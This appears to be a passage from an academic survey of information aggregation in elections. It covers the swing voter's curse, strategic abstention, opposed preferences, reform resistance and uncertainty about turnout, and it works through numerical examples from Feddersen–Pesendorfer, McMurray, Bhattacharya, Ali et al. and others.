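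The published proof of the first proposition did not account for this possibility. It equated the probability of a vote for B in β with the probability of a vote for A in β plus the informed share. The correct sum is the probability of a vote for B in α plus the informed share, because B gains the informed vote when the state is β rather than α. Bahar Leventoglu discovered the error, and Fey and Kim (2000) gave a correct proof in a comment also titled *The Swing Voter's Curse*.

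Their proof makes more use of the voter's indifference. If A has more support than B among everyone except the informed voters, a tie is more likely in β. A voter who is still indifferent between A and B must have a prior that leans towards α. She therefore still gives more weight to α than to β when one side leads by a single vote. In α, A has both the informed votes and the extra partisans, so the side one vote behind is usually B, the wrong one. The harm her vote does there outweighs any good it does in β, and the proposition holds for electorates of any size. Fey and Kim add that the error does not affect the other results, and that those results already imply the curse in sufficiently large electorates.

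### Different thresholds and noisy evidence

The model is simpler when all independents have the same threshold and informed voters are infallible, but abstention does not depend on either assumption. Feddersen and Pesendorfer sketched the extension to different thresholds in a footnote. A vote for A is pivotal when the other votes are tied or A is one vote behind, and a vote for B is pivotal when they are tied or B is one vote behind. A is more likely to be behind in β, where it has less support, so a voter should give α a slightly lower probability when she considers voting for A than when she considers voting for B. If her threshold lies between these two probabilities, α is not likely enough to justify a vote for A and too likely to justify a vote for B, so she abstains.

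The size of the gap depends on how clearly the election separates the states. In a large electorate, the chance that A trails by one vote is the chance of a tie multiplied by the square root of the ratio of B's expected votes to A's. If ties are equally likely in both states and the right alternative gets 52.4 per cent of the vote, the two probabilities are 48.8 and 51.2 per cent, so few uninformed independents abstain unless many have thresholds near one half. If the right alternative gets 65 per cent, the probabilities are 42 and 58 per cent, and the abstaining group is much larger. Neither gap closes as the electorate grows, because the ratio of A's votes to B's stays the same.

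Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1999), in *Abstention in Elections with Asymmetric Information and Diverse Preferences*, developed this into a full model with signals of varying quality. Some of the electorate always abstains, and a large election still aggregates information. In their examples, better-informed people vote more often, but a rise in the share of informed people can increase abstention, which cannot happen in the 1996 model. They also found that if information is concentrated in one part of the population, the people who vote are unrepresentative but the outcome is not biased. This result depends on the remaining voters knowing about the imbalance and offsetting it. It is surprising because observers often take unequal turnout as evidence of unequal influence.

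Abstention can still disappear. McMurray (2013), in *Aggregating Information by Voting*, notes that voters' private leanings in the 1999 model may be large compared with the differences between neighbouring states. If so, as the electorate grows, people increasingly vote on their leanings and rely on others to supply the information. Responsive voters become rare in the 1997 model for much the same reason.

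### Expertise by degree

In the 1996 model a voter either knows the state or knows nothing, and the size of each group is an assumption. McMurray lets expertise, the probability that a citizen is right, vary continuously between one half and one. Each citizen knows her own expertise but only the distribution of other people's. All citizens want the right alternative, so there are no partisans, and the prior is one half. In equilibrium a citizen votes for the alternative she thinks better if her expertise exceeds a cut-off T, and otherwise abstains, even though she has an opinion and some evidence for it.

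We can find T in a large electorate with the same square-root rule. Let m be the average probability that a vote is right, among those who vote. The right side then has m/(1 − m) times as many votes as the wrong side, and a mistaken vote is √(m/(1 − m)) times as likely to be pivotal as a correct one. At the cut-off the two risks balance, so

T/(1 − T) = √(m/(1 − m)).

A citizen should vote if the odds that she is right exceed the square root of the odds that a typical voter is right. If expertise is uniform between one half and one, and citizens vote when theirs exceeds T, the average expertise of voters, m, is (1 + T)/2. Squaring both sides of the threshold condition gives T²/(1 − T)² = (1 + T)/(1 − T), which simplifies to T² = 1 − T², so T is about 0.71. About 59 per cent of citizens vote, including those with expertise between 0.71 and 0.75, who are below the average for all citizens.

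Some citizens who are not near-perfect experts keep voting as the electorate grows, even though the number of better-informed citizens grows without limit. The choice between voting and abstaining depends on the average quality of the votes, not on their number. The winner's expected lead grows with the electorate, but so does the variance of that lead, and the ratio between the chances of winning and losing by one vote stays fixed.

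Turnout is similar under different distributions of expertise. McMurray finds that 52 per cent vote when expertise is rare, and 56 per cent when even the best-informed citizen is right only 51 per cent of the time. The winning margins differ much more. They are 71 per cent of the votes cast under the uniform distribution, 52 per cent when expertise is rare and 1 per cent when even the best-informed citizen knows little. McMurray considers this last case the most realistic because most real margins are small. But conflicting interests also make elections close, as the partisans do in the 1996 model, so a narrow result is weak evidence that voters know little.

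Infallible voters reduce the turnout of everyone else without removing it. Suppose that a fifth of the electorate is infallible and the rest have uniform expertise as before. The cut-off rises to about 0.79 and 54 per cent of the electorate votes. (McMurray gives 60 per cent, but that calculation weights the infallible by their share of the electorate, when they make up a larger share of those who vote.)

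Compulsory voting would make the decision worse. If there are 20 citizens on average, with uniformly distributed expertise, and all of them vote, the majority is wrong about 1.1 per cent of the time. If only those with expertise above 0.71 vote, it is wrong about 0.5 per cent of the time. The extra votes contain evidence, but each ballot counts equally however confident the voter is, and a voter can reduce the weight of her opinion only by abstaining. More generally, McMurray proves that the voting strategy with the highest chance of a right choice involves some abstention and is also an equilibrium. Keeping out citizens who would choose to vote also does harm, because even the votes of those just above the cut-off improve the decision.

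Better information can move turnout in either direction. It makes the person who receives it more willing to vote, and it makes others more willing to leave the decision to her. If citizens who already vote become better informed, the cut-off for voting rises and turnout falls. If citizens just below the cut-off learn enough to cross it, turnout rises. McMurray (2010), in *Empirical Evidence of Strategic Voter Abstention*, found some support for this in American surveys, where people's rank within their own state in education and political knowledge was a better predictor of whether they voted than their absolute level.

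### When abstaining and offsetting go wrong

The offsetting in the 1996 model requires the uninformed to know how far one group of partisans outnumbers the other. In the 36–28–36 example the informed independents are 3.6 per cent of the electorate, so the right alternative wins in both states only if the uninformed offset the partisan gap to within 3.6 points. Suppose they know only that A's lead among partisans is either 4 points or 12. If it is 4, they need to give B extra votes equal to between 0.4 and 7.6 per cent of the electorate. If it is 12, they need to give B between 8.4 and 15.6 per cent. These ranges don't overlap, so the election must sometimes choose wrongly, however well the voters reason.

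Some uninformed voters may also vote out of habit or a sense of duty, or because they overrate what they know. The other uninformed voters can compensate up to a point if they know how many will do so, as strategic voters can for sincere ones. Suppose voters think β slightly more likely, and half the uninformed independents in the example therefore vote for B. The other half can restore the balance if about half of them vote for A and the rest abstain. If more than about 68 per cent of the uninformed independents vote for B, B wins in both states even if all the other uninformed independents vote for A.

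Voting on a first impression does less harm, and can even do good, when candidates choose their policies with voters in mind. Klingelhofer studied elections in which some uninformed voters always back the platform they prefer, without considering when their votes are pivotal. The better candidate still wins but must offer a policy closer to what the median voter wants, so the majority is better off. Feddersen and Pesendorfer point out that a winner may learn from the vote totals and adjust policy. Votes then have some influence even when they are not pivotal, so a voter with weak evidence has a reason to vote on it.

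Abstaining to let informed voters decide also makes sense only for someone who shares their preferences. In experiments reported in *Voting in the Dark* (2025), uninformed voters guessed instead of abstaining when they believed that informed elites had opposing preferences. Ekmekci and Lauermann (2019) showed in *Information Aggregation in Poisson-Elections* that even when voters have common interests and can abstain, some equilibria produce the wrong winner if the expected number of voters differs between states of the world.

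Instead of abstaining, an uninformed voter could delegate her vote to someone she trusts, which would give an informed opinion more weight rather than only avoid diluting it. Dhillon, Kotsialou and colleagues (2023), in *Information Aggregation with Delegation of Votes*, compared the two options in electorates with partisans. A voter who cannot tell partisans from independents may delegate to a partisan by mistake. Even so, the best equilibrium with delegation is at least as good as the best one without it, in electorates of any size. But delegation also adds bad equilibria, in which too many people delegate to the same few voters and much of the electorate's information goes unused.

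## When the same news moves voters in opposite directions

An uninformed voter who abstains trusts better-informed voters to want what she wants. In Bhattacharya's example of a country voting on whether to join the World Trade Organization, some better-informed voters want the opposite. Industrial workers and farmers respond to the same news in opposite ways, so what a voter can infer from a tie about the state of the world depends on which group is responding. Such an election can pick the wrong alternative almost every time, in electorates of any size, even if a clear majority of voters have aligned preferences and everyone reasons correctly.

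### The support curve

Let H(p) be the share of the electorate that would prefer A if everyone believed state α had probability p. As p rises past a voter's threshold of doubt, she switches from B to A if she is aligned and from A to B if she is misaligned. H therefore rises where more aligned than misaligned voters have their thresholds, and falls where more misaligned voters do. Most voters would prefer A if they knew the state was α, and most would prefer B if they knew it was β. H must therefore be higher at p = 1 than at p = 0, but it can fall in between.

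In the 2013 published version of his article, Bhattacharya showed that if H rises throughout, large elections aggregate information under any voting rule. If H falls anywhere, many voting rules have equilibria that give the wrong outcome with high probability.

The proof turns on how H compares at two beliefs. Suppose signals are right with probability q. At any induced belief, voters with a signal for A end up with a higher probability for α, p_A, than voters with a signal for B, who end up at p_B. A's expected share of the vote is then

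- qH(p_A) + (1 − q)H(p_B) in α,
- (1 − q)H(p_A) + qH(p_B) in β.

A's expected vote share is higher in α than in β by (2q − 1)[H(p_A) − H(p_B)]. If H is increasing, this difference is positive whatever voters believe. The argument for electorates without opposed interests then applies, so the election picks the alternative that informed voters would choose.

If H falls over some range of beliefs, sufficiently weak signals can put both p_A and p_B in that range. A then gets a smaller vote share in α than in β. Under some voting rule, ties are equally likely in both states at a belief in that range, and A wins in β but loses in α. *Supplement to "Preference Monotonicity and Information Aggregation in Elections"* (Bhattacharya, 2013) adds a case that does not depend on the voting rule. Near a peak or trough of H, some signal quality makes H(p_A) and H(p_B) equal. A then gets the same vote share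 in both states, so a tie is no evidence about the state, and the same alternative wins in both whatever share A needs to win.

Bhattacharya's 2007 draft had a stricter condition, that everyone who wants A in β must also want it in α, which rules out misaligned voters. The published condition allows them if aligned voters outnumber them at every threshold. Suppose 60 per cent of voters are aligned and 20 per cent misaligned, and both groups have thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1. H then rises steadily, and the misaligned voters only narrow the margins. The number of misaligned voters matters less than whether their thresholds cluster where few aligned voters have theirs.

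### An election that gets both states wrong

Suppose 60 per cent of voters are aligned, half of them with a threshold of 0.2 and half with a threshold of 0.8. The other 40 per cent are misaligned and prefer A whenever α is less likely than not. If everybody knew the state, A would get 60 per cent of the vote in α and 40 per cent in β. As the believed probability of α increases, H rises from 40 per cent below 0.2 to 70 per cent between 0.2 and 0.5, falls to 30 per cent between 0.5 and 0.8, and rises again to 60 per cent above 0.8.

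The two states are equally likely, signals are right 60 per cent of the time, a simple majority decides and everyone votes sincerely. A voter gives α a probability of 0.6 after a signal for A and 0.4 after a signal for B. Neither signal moves an aligned voter past her threshold, so the aligned voters split evenly, with 30 per cent of the electorate voting for A and 30 per cent for B. Only the misaligned voters, the other 40 per cent, respond to their signals, and they vote for A when their signals favour B. A therefore gets 30 + 0.4 × 40 = 46 per cent of the vote in α and 30 + 0.6 × 40 = 54 per cent in β.

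The shares are equally far from one half, so a tie is equally likely in both states. A voter who assumes her vote is pivotal therefore still gives α a probability of one half before using her signal, and her best choice is to vote sincerely. Sincere voting is thus an equilibrium for any number of voters, but the wrong alternative becomes more likely to win as voters are added. With 1,001 voters, it wins about 99 per cent of the time in each state.

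There are also better equilibria. We can find them by looking for beliefs at which some voters are indifferent and may split their votes. Excluding cases in which everybody votes for the same alternative, a large electorate has five equilibria in which voters with the same preferences and signal use the same strategy.

| Induced belief | A's share in α | A's share in β | Winner in α, in β |
|---|---|---|---|
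| 1/7 (0.14) | 52% | 48% | A, B |
| 3/11 (0.27) | 70% | 70% | A, A |
| 1/2 | 46% | 54% | B, A |
| 8/11 (0.73) | 30% | 30% | B, B |
| 6/7 (0.86) | 52% | 48% | A, B |

The equilibria in the first and last rows aggregate information. At an induced belief of 1/7, even a voter with a signal for A gives α a probability of only 0.2. All misaligned voters vote for A and all aligned voters with a threshold of 0.8 vote for B, regardless of their signals. Aligned voters with a threshold of 0.2 and a signal for A are indifferent. If two thirds of them vote for A, they add 12 percentage points in α and 8 in β to the 40 per cent from misaligned voters, so A gets 52 per cent in α and 48 per cent in β. With 1,001 voters, the equilibrium picks A in α about 98 per cent of the time and B in β about 77 per cent of the time. With 10,001 voters, it is almost always right.

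Voters may not reach a good equilibrium. Suppose they gradually shift their belief towards the one that a tie would justify, though, as before, the model itself contains no such process. If they start out thinking α between 3/11 (about 27 per cent) and 8/11 (about 73 per cent) likely, they end at one half, where the election goes wrong in both states. They reach a good equilibrium only if they start outside that range, even though their evidence gives α even odds. No single aligned voter can improve matters by changing her vote, though a group that changed their votes together might.

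A different prior would not help much. Sincere voting remains an equilibrium with the same vote shares for any prior between 0.4 and 0.6. With a prior of 0.3 and 1,001 voters, there is still an equilibrium in which A gets about 46 per cent of the vote in α and 54 per cent in β. Better signals help more. If they are right more than 80 per cent of the time, no equilibrium picks the wrong alternative in both states, because signals for A and for B then leave voters' beliefs too far apart to fall on either side of the dip at one half. Some equilibria still elect the same alternative in both states.

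### A challenger who may be on either side

The dip in H appears naturally on the left–right line that political scientists use to describe voters. In *Condorcet Jury Theorem in a Spatial Model of Elections*, Bhattacharya (2021) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about where candidates stand. If voters know which candidate is further left but not by how much, every equilibrium aggregates their information. If they do not know which candidate is further left, a large electorate has three equilibria, only one of which aggregates their information.

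In one example, the incumbent, B, is at 0 on a line from −1 to 1. The challenger, A, is at 0.2 in state α and at −0.2 in state β. A voter's loss is the square of her distance from the winner. A voter at position x who believes the state is α with probability p prefers A if x(2p − 1) is at least 0.1. So a voter at 0.5 wants the challenger if she is at least 60 per cent sure that he is on the right, and a voter at 0.25 needs to be 70 per cent sure. Anyone within 0.1 of the incumbent always prefers the incumbent. At p = ½ nobody wants the challenger, because a squared loss makes voters averse to the risk that he is on the wrong side. H is therefore U-shaped. As p rises, H first falls as left-wing voters switch to the incumbent, then rises as right-wing voters switch to the challenger.

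Suppose 20 per cent of voters are left of −0.5, 10 per cent are between −0.5 and −0.1, 15 per cent are within 0.1 of the incumbent, 35 per cent are spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.5, and 20 per cent are right of 0.5. An informed electorate would give the challenger 55 per cent in α and 30 per cent in β. With equal priors and signals that are right 60 per cent of the time, the equilibria under majority rule are as follows.

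- In what Bhattacharya calls activist voting, the induced belief is one half. Only voters beyond 0.5 on either side respond to their signals, and the challenger gets 20 per cent in both states.
- In block voting, voters who suppose they are pivotal are almost certain of β. The left votes for the challenger and everyone else for the incumbent. The challenger gets about 30 per cent in both states, but slightly more in β, so a tie does point to β.
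- In the good equilibrium, the induced belief in α is about 0.84. The challenger gets 50.5 per cent in α and 49.5 per cent in β.

In the first two equilibria, the incumbent wins in both states, although a majority would prefer the challenger in state α. Under some other voting rules, no equilibrium produces the result an informed electorate would choose in both states. For example, if the challenger needed only 25 per cent of the vote, an informed electorate would elect him in both states. But he gets only 20 per cent under activist voting, and in the remaining equilibria he gets more than 25 per cent in one state and less in the other.

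### Abstention among opponents

Allowing people to abstain does not solve the problem and can create one. *The Swing Voter's Curse with Adversarial Preferences* (Kim and Fey 2005, published 2007) adds opposed interests to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model of abstention, in which a voter either knows the state or has only the prior. The independents are matchers, who want A in state α and B in state β, and a smaller number of nonmatchers, who want the reverse.

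An uninformed matcher who is indifferent between A and B prefers to abstain, for the same reason as in the original model. Matchers outnumber nonmatchers among the informed, so a random vote tends to override informed voters who share her preferences. An uninformed nonmatcher in the same position strictly prefers to vote, because her payoffs are the opposite of a matcher's and she gains from any harm a random vote does to matchers.

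One of Kim and Fey's examples has 30 per cent partisans of A, 1 per cent partisans of B, 35 per cent matchers and 34 per cent nonmatchers, with one independent in ten informed. In state β, A's partisans and the nonmatchers both want A, and together they are 64 per cent of the electorate. Yet there is an equilibrium in which B wins in β. All the uninformed nonmatchers vote for B, while 5 per cent of the uninformed matchers vote for A and the rest abstain. The votes, as percentages of the electorate, are

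- for A: 30 partisans + 1.6 uninformed matchers + 3.4 informed nonmatchers = 35.0,
- for B: 1 partisan + 30.6 uninformed nonmatchers + 3.5 informed matchers = 35.1.

With a lead of a tenth of a point, B would need an electorate of roughly three million to win 98 per cent of the time. In a smaller electorate, B's chance of winning would be closer to 50 per cent, which is hardly better when 64 per cent of voters want A.

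Abstention is part of the cause. Uninformed matchers abstain when they are close to indifferent, so in that range a rise in the probability of α changes only the nonmatchers' votes, from A to B. A's lead therefore falls where H would have risen if everyone had voted.

However, the failure occurs only if the gap between the two groups of partisans is at least as large as the gap between matchers and nonmatchers, but no larger than the share of uninformed nonmatchers. If 15 per cent of the independents in the example were informed instead of 10, every equilibrium of a large electorate would elect A in both states. Even with 10 per cent, there is another equilibrium in which A gets 64 per cent of the vote in both states. The frustrated majority consists of A's partisans and the nonmatchers. It cannot exceed two thirds of the electorate, because there are fewer nonmatchers than matchers and A's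 partisans can outnumber B's by no more than the number of nonmatchers. The extreme case is an electorate split equally among A's partisans, matchers and nonmatchers.

### When voters do not know which side they are on

So far each voter has known which group she belongs to. With many reforms, people are also unsure about that. A worker, for example, may not know whether she would find a job in the industry that expands. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) shows that a majority can reject a reform that would benefit a majority, even if no voter has private information or reasons about being pivotal.

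In one example, 40 per cent of the population work in a sector where everyone is certain to gain from a reform. The other 60 per cent work in a sector where a third will gain and two thirds will lose, and nobody there knows who. Each winner gains 0.2 and each loser loses 0.2. The reform would make 60 per cent of people better off and raise total income. But each person in the second sector has an expected loss of 0.2 × ⅔ − 0.2 × ⅓, or about 0.067, so 60 per cent vote against it.

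Uncertainty can also lead voters to pass a reform that most will regret. In a second example, 90 per cent of people are in the uncertain sector. Of the whole population, 20 per cent will move out of that sector and gain 0.3 each, and 70 per cent will stay and lose 0.067 each. The expected gain for someone in the sector is 0.015, so everybody votes for a reform that harms 70 per cent of the population. Fernandez and Rodrik argue that the two mistakes do not cancel out, because people learn how they fare once a reform passes and can repeal it later, whereas rejecting a reform reveals nothing. They use this to explain why businesses in South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey first opposed trade reforms imposed by authoritarian governments and later defended them.

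*Resistance to Reform* (2004), a comment on their article in the same journal, weakens the second half of that argument. A reform encourages people to move into the activities that benefit from it. Those who have moved will vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it had they known their prospects at the start. The bias towards the status quo therefore depends on how quickly people adapt.

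In both of Fernandez and Rodrik's examples, people vote for what they expect to be better for themselves. *The Political Economy of Zero-Sum Thinking* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2025) shows that private information can make voters reject a reform they all expect to gain from. Suppose Ann, Bella and Carol vote on a reform that will give two of them 2 each and cost the third 3. Each is equally likely to be the loser, so each expects to gain ⅓. Each has a small chance λ of privately learning whether she would gain or lose.

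Suppose that Bella and Carol vote for the reform only if they have learned that they will gain. Ann, who has learned nothing, can change the result only if one of them votes for the reform and the other against. The one who votes for it must be a winner, so one of the other two voters, Ann included, is a winner and the other is a loser. The voter who opposes the reform has probably learned nothing either, so Ann's chance of gaining is 1/(2 − λ), or about one half instead of two thirds, and her expected payoff is about −½. She therefore votes against the reform, and Bella and Carol do the same if they have learned nothing. The reform then passes only if both winners have learned that they are winners, which happens one time in a hundred when λ is 0.1.

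Uninformed voters all voting for the reform is also an equilibrium. A vote against it can then only come from somebody who knows she will lose. Ann is therefore pivotal only when the loser is someone else, so she votes for the reform. As in the earlier examples, the good outcome depends on which equilibrium voters play.

Ali and colleagues call a choice adversely correlated if good news for some number of other voters, up to half of them, would turn an uninformed voter against the reform. When information is scarce, an equilibrium that rejects the better policy exists if and only if the choice is adversely correlated. Without adverse correlation, every equilibrium selects the better policy with near certainty.

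The result does not depend on few voters being informed. Suppose that in a large electorate with the same payoffs, two thirds will gain and half the voters know how they will fare. If the uninformed all vote against the reform, it gets only the votes of the informed winners, a third of the electorate. A tie would require informed winners to make up half the electorate. Only a sixth of the electorate would then be uninformed winners, and another sixth uninformed losers, so Ann would again have an even chance of gaining and would vote against. This remains an equilibrium as long as fewer than two thirds of voters are informed.

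Whether adverse correlation arises depends on what voters learn as well as how many of them learn it. If their news concerns only how many people will gain, good news for others is good news for Ann, and adverse correlation cannot arise. If it concerns only who will gain, adverse correlation arises whenever the losses are large enough relative to the gains. Compensating the losers works against adverse correlation. An earlier version, *The Perverse Politics of Polarization* (Ali, Mihm and Siga 2017), gives the example of a trade reform whose gains and losses everybody shares equally. A voter who supposes that others have good news then knows that she will gain too. But as Fernandez and Rodrik note, a majority may go back on a promise of compensation once the reform is in place, so voters who expect this have no reason to be reassured by the promise.

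Ali and colleagues apply the theory to the American bank rescue of 2008. The House of Representatives rejected the rescue bill on 29 September, then passed it on 3 October after a market collapse had shown that the danger was widespread. This fits the distinction between the two kinds of news, but the episode doesn't test the theory because it also fits simpler explanations, in which legislators became more frightened or came under more pressure.

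Acharya (2016), in *Information aggregation failure in a model of social mobility*, found a similar failure in a vote on redistribution. Low-income voters have a small chance of becoming rich under the existing policy. They judge that chance correctly, and on average they would gain from a more redistributive policy. Yet in one equilibrium the vast majority of them vote to keep the existing policy, and its probability of winning can approach certainty as the electorate grows. People who overestimated their chances of becoming rich would vote the same way, so one cannot tell from the votes alone whether these voters are strategic or too optimistic.

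### How common such conflict is

In the 2007 draft, Bhattacharya argues that opposed interests are the normal case once voters care about more than one issue. Suppose an incumbent is in the centre on both taxes and policing, and a challenger is either well to the left on taxes or well to the right on policing. People on the left on both issues want the challenger only in the first case, and people on the right on both want him only in the second. An electorate with diverse enough views will contain two such opposed groups unless the challenger's two possible positions lie in the same direction from the incumbent.

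From this the draft concludes that successful aggregation is an artefact of assuming a single issue. The published condition makes that too strong, because H falls only if the misaligned group outnumbers the aligned at some threshold, and having two issues does not guarantee that. The reason H would fall is easier to see in the left–right example, where uncertainty itself drives voters on both sides away from the challenger. The same should hold for any risky proposal whose possible beneficiaries differ from one state to the other. The 2021 paper gives the example of a city voting on a tax to build a school before anyone has decided which of its two districts will get it.

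Bhattacharya cites a study by Gabriel Lenz that bears on how common this uncertainty is. It covers issues in American, British and Dutch elections, including social security in 2000 and European integration in 1997. On each issue, fewer than half of the respondents could initially say which candidate stood on which side. The share is presumably lower still in primaries and local contests, where party labels help less. But some of Lenz's respondents may have been sure of a wrong answer. Such voters behave differently from the ones the theory concerns, who think either answer possible.

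Bhattacharya also points to how often referendums fail. By 2021 Australians had approved 8 of 44 proposed constitutional amendments, and American voters had passed about 41 per cent of state ballot initiatives since 1904. These rates are weak evidence, because many proposals fail that informed voters would not want either, and an Australian amendment also needs majorities in most of the states. The 1990s referendums on European integration, another of the examples, do not fit the model well. The far left and far right both opposed the Maastricht Treaty, which resembles activist voting. But in the model the two extremes support the alternative whose position is uncertain, so the example works only if staying out of the treaty was the uncertain option, and one would expect the treaty to be the uncertain one.

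Perceived conflict is widespread. Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, surveyed 20,400 US residents about whether gains for one group tend to come at the expense of others. People who think so are more likely to support redistribution and affirmative action, but also tighter limits on immigration, so the belief is not confined to one side of politics. It could make the failure that Ali and colleagues describe more likely, because people who hold it will take good news for others as bad news for themselves even when their interests coincide. But in these models, a voter who opposes immigration whatever its effects is a partisan, and partisans do not make H fall. H falls because of voters who would change sides on learning who gains, and the association between zero-sum beliefs and policy views does not show how many voters would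 do so.

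## When voters are unsure about the electorate, or signals cannot separate the states

Partisans can also keep an election from aggregating information if nobody knows how many there are on each side. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's 1997 theorem generally fails in that case, and the share of voters whose votes depend on their signals no longer shrinks to zero as the electorate grows.

### One vote count, two unknowns

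Suppose again that independents make up 36 per cent of the electorate, that one in ten of them knows the state, and that the partisans split 36 to 28. Now, whatever the state, A's and B's partisans are equally likely to have the 8-point lead, and states α and β are equally likely. If all the independents knew the state, their votes would outweigh the lead and the right alternative would always win. But informed independents are only 3.6 per cent of the electorate. The uninformed independents, who make up 32.4 per cent, know neither the state nor which side has more partisans.

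The table gives the votes for A and B, as percentages of the electorate, in two equilibria of a large election. As in the swing voter's curse model, people may abstain and the number of voters is random.

| Partisans favour | State | Uninformed split evenly | Winner | 8% vote for B, other uninformed abstain | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | α | 55.8 to 44.2 | A | 39.6 to 36.0 | A |
| A | β | 52.2 to 47.8 | A (wrong) | 36.0 to 39.6 | B |
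| B | α | 47.8 to 52.2 | B (wrong) | 31.6 to 44.0 | B (wrong) |
| B | β | 44.2 to 55.8 | B | 28.0 to 47.6 | B |

When the uninformed split evenly, the closest contests are the two in which most partisans are on the wrong side. A voter who supposes that her vote is pivotal can therefore be almost sure that the partisans lean the wrong way. But she does not know which way they lean, so she still gives α a probability of one half and is indifferent between A and B.

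An indifferent voter would abstain if the distribution were known, but here she prefers to vote, even if she picks a side by tossing a coin. This is because a side that is one vote behind is usually the side with fewer partisans, which in these close contests is the right one. All the uninformed voters therefore vote, their votes cancel out, and the wrong alternative wins half the time, however large the electorate.

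This equilibrium is fragile. If slightly more uninformed voters chose B than A, the closest contest would be the one in the second row of the table, a tie would be evidence for β, and the other uninformed voters would want to vote for B too. In the lopsided equilibrium on the right of the table, uninformed voters vote as if they knew that A had more partisans. When A does have more partisans, their votes offset its lead and the right alternative wins in both states. When B has more partisans, their votes add to its lead and B wins even in α. Overall, the wrong alternative wins a quarter of the time in this equilibrium. There is also a mirror-image equilibrium that favours A.

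No strategy shared by all uninformed voters does better than that, because cancelling a lead for A takes between 4.4 and 11.6 points of extra votes for B, and cancelling a lead for B takes as many for A. A larger number of informed voters would solve the problem, but only if they outnumbered the partisan lead. They would have to make up more than 8 per cent of the electorate, or 22 per cent of independents instead of 10.

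### Why voters keep following their signals

Now suppose nobody knows the state for certain, each independent has a signal that is right 60 per cent of the time, and everyone must vote. The partisan lead is equally likely to be anything from 20 points for B to 20 points for A. If the independents follow their signals, they add 7.2 points to the right alternative's margin, which is 60 − 40 = 20 per cent of their 36 points.

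A tie then requires B's partisans to lead by 7.2 points in α and A's partisans to lead by 7.2 points in β. These leads are equally likely, so a tie is evidence about the strength of the partisans but not about the state. Each independent therefore does best to follow her own signal, which makes sincere voting an equilibrium. All the independents stay responsive however large the electorate becomes.

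But the right alternative loses whenever the partisans on the other side lead by more than 7.2 points, which happens 12.8/40 = 32 per cent of the time. If the independents had known the lead, they would have offset it. Ekmekci and Lauermann describe the general difficulty as one of inversion, since the vote depends on two unknowns and voters cannot infer from a close result the unknown that matters to them.

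This kind of uncertainty also makes pivotal votes much more common. With 100,001 voters, a vote had less than one chance in a trillion of being pivotal in the earlier example, where the distribution was known. Here the chance is about one in 20,000, because the partisan lead might be exactly the size that produces a tie. Pivotal reasoning is therefore less far-fetched in this electorate, although it only confirms the sincere vote.

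### A candidate who knows the electorate better than the voters do

In the models so far, chance determines the state, but in Gul and Pesendorfer's *Partisan politics and election failure with ignorant voters* (2009), the unknown state is the policy that one of the candidates has chosen. When both candidates offer the same policy, voters prefer one of them because of that candidate's personality. The preferred candidate can win with a partisan policy even though every voter prefers the opponent's policy.

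*Partisan Politics and Aggregation Failure with Ignorant Voters* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2004), an earlier draft, shows the mechanism without personalities. One candidate has a fixed, known policy. The other, the opportunist, chooses between a moderate policy and a partisan one. Half the electorate are independents, who all like the moderate policy best and the partisan policy least. The other half are partisans of one candidate or the other. The opportunist learns the proportions from private polling, but the voters don't know them. Each independent learns the opportunist's choice with some probability, say 20 per cent.

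The opportunist values winning with the partisan policy at 1 and winning with the moderate policy at µ < 1. He chooses the partisan policy when he has enough partisans to win with it, and the moderate policy when the race would be close, because he might then lose with the partisan one. If µ is close to 1, he chooses the moderate policy even when the partisan one would only slightly raise his risk of losing.

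An uninformed independent who assumes her vote is pivotal must also assume the race is close. She concludes that a candidate who cares mostly about winning has probably chosen the moderate policy, so she votes for him. But all uninformed independents reason this way, and their support lets him choose the partisan policy and still win in most elections. If every split of the partisans is equally likely, he wins with the partisan policy 80 per cent of the time and with the moderate policy 20 per cent. Informed voters would have elected his opponent in that 80 per cent of elections.

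A candidate who cares more about policy does less damage by choosing the partisan policy, because voters trust him less. Suppose that µ is one half and that independents' utility from the known candidate's policy is uniformly distributed between their utilities from the other two policies. Then two thirds of the uninformed support the opportunist. He wins with the partisan policy 53 per cent of the time, wins with the moderate policy 20 per cent of the time, and loses with the moderate policy 27 per cent of the time. The election still goes wrong 80 per cent of the time, counting both his partisan wins and his moderate losses. When partisan strength is uniformly distributed, the failure rate in this model always equals the uninformed share of independents.

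The failure depends on voters being unsure about both the distribution of preferences and the opportunist's policy. If voters know the distribution, the opportunist in a large electorate almost always chooses the moderate policy and wins, even if few voters see his choice. If the opportunist, like the voters, does not know the distribution, and he cares mostly about winning, he can no longer win with the partisan policy. He either offers the moderate policy and wins or, when too few voters are informed, offers the partisan one and loses.

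Letting the opportunist publicise his policy at no cost does not help either if he cares mostly about winning. Gul and Pesendorfer suggest that credible information from his opponent might help, so negative campaigning could be useful.

As evidence that voters know little about each other, they cite a survey from 1990 and 1991 in which only 47 per cent could name the party with a majority in the Senate. This is weak evidence, since someone who cannot name the majority party may still have seen a recent poll. Polls would help a good deal. Suppose again that one in ten independents is informed, but that the partisan lead could take any value. A poll of 1,000 people that correctly told partisans from independents would estimate the lead with a standard error of about 2.5 points. If the uninformed voted to offset the published lead, the informed 3.6 per cent would decide the election whenever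 the poll was within 3.6 points of the truth, which would happen about 85 per cent of the time. The wrong alternative would then win about 8 per cent of the time. But this requires the uninformed to read the poll and vote against the side it shows ahead among partisans.

### When turnout depends on the state

Voters may also be unsure how many others will vote. This is harmless if the expected number is the same in both states, but it might differ. Ekmekci and Lauermann give the example of a vote on an economic reform, where the cost of taking time to vote depends on people's economic circumstances, which also bear on whether the reform is desirable.

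Ekmekci and Lauermann's model has no partisans, and all voters want A in α and B in β. The number of voters is random, with different averages in the two states. Roger Myerson showed in 1998 that some equilibrium of such an election still aggregates information. Ekmekci and Lauermann found that in the equilibria that fail to do so, the alternative that is right in the state with fewer voters on average wins in both states.

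In the simplest case, everyone votes for B. A single vote can still matter because the number of voters is random, so a voter may turn out to be the only one or one of two. Suppose the average number of other voters is 20 in α and 10 in β. A voter's choice is then about 12,000 times as likely to affect the result in β as in α. She is more likely to be voting in α, where turnout is twice as high on average, but this only reduces the odds on β to about 6,000 to 1. She would vote for B even with a strong signal for A, so everyone voting for B is an equilibrium. Ekmekci and Lauermann call this effect the participation curse.

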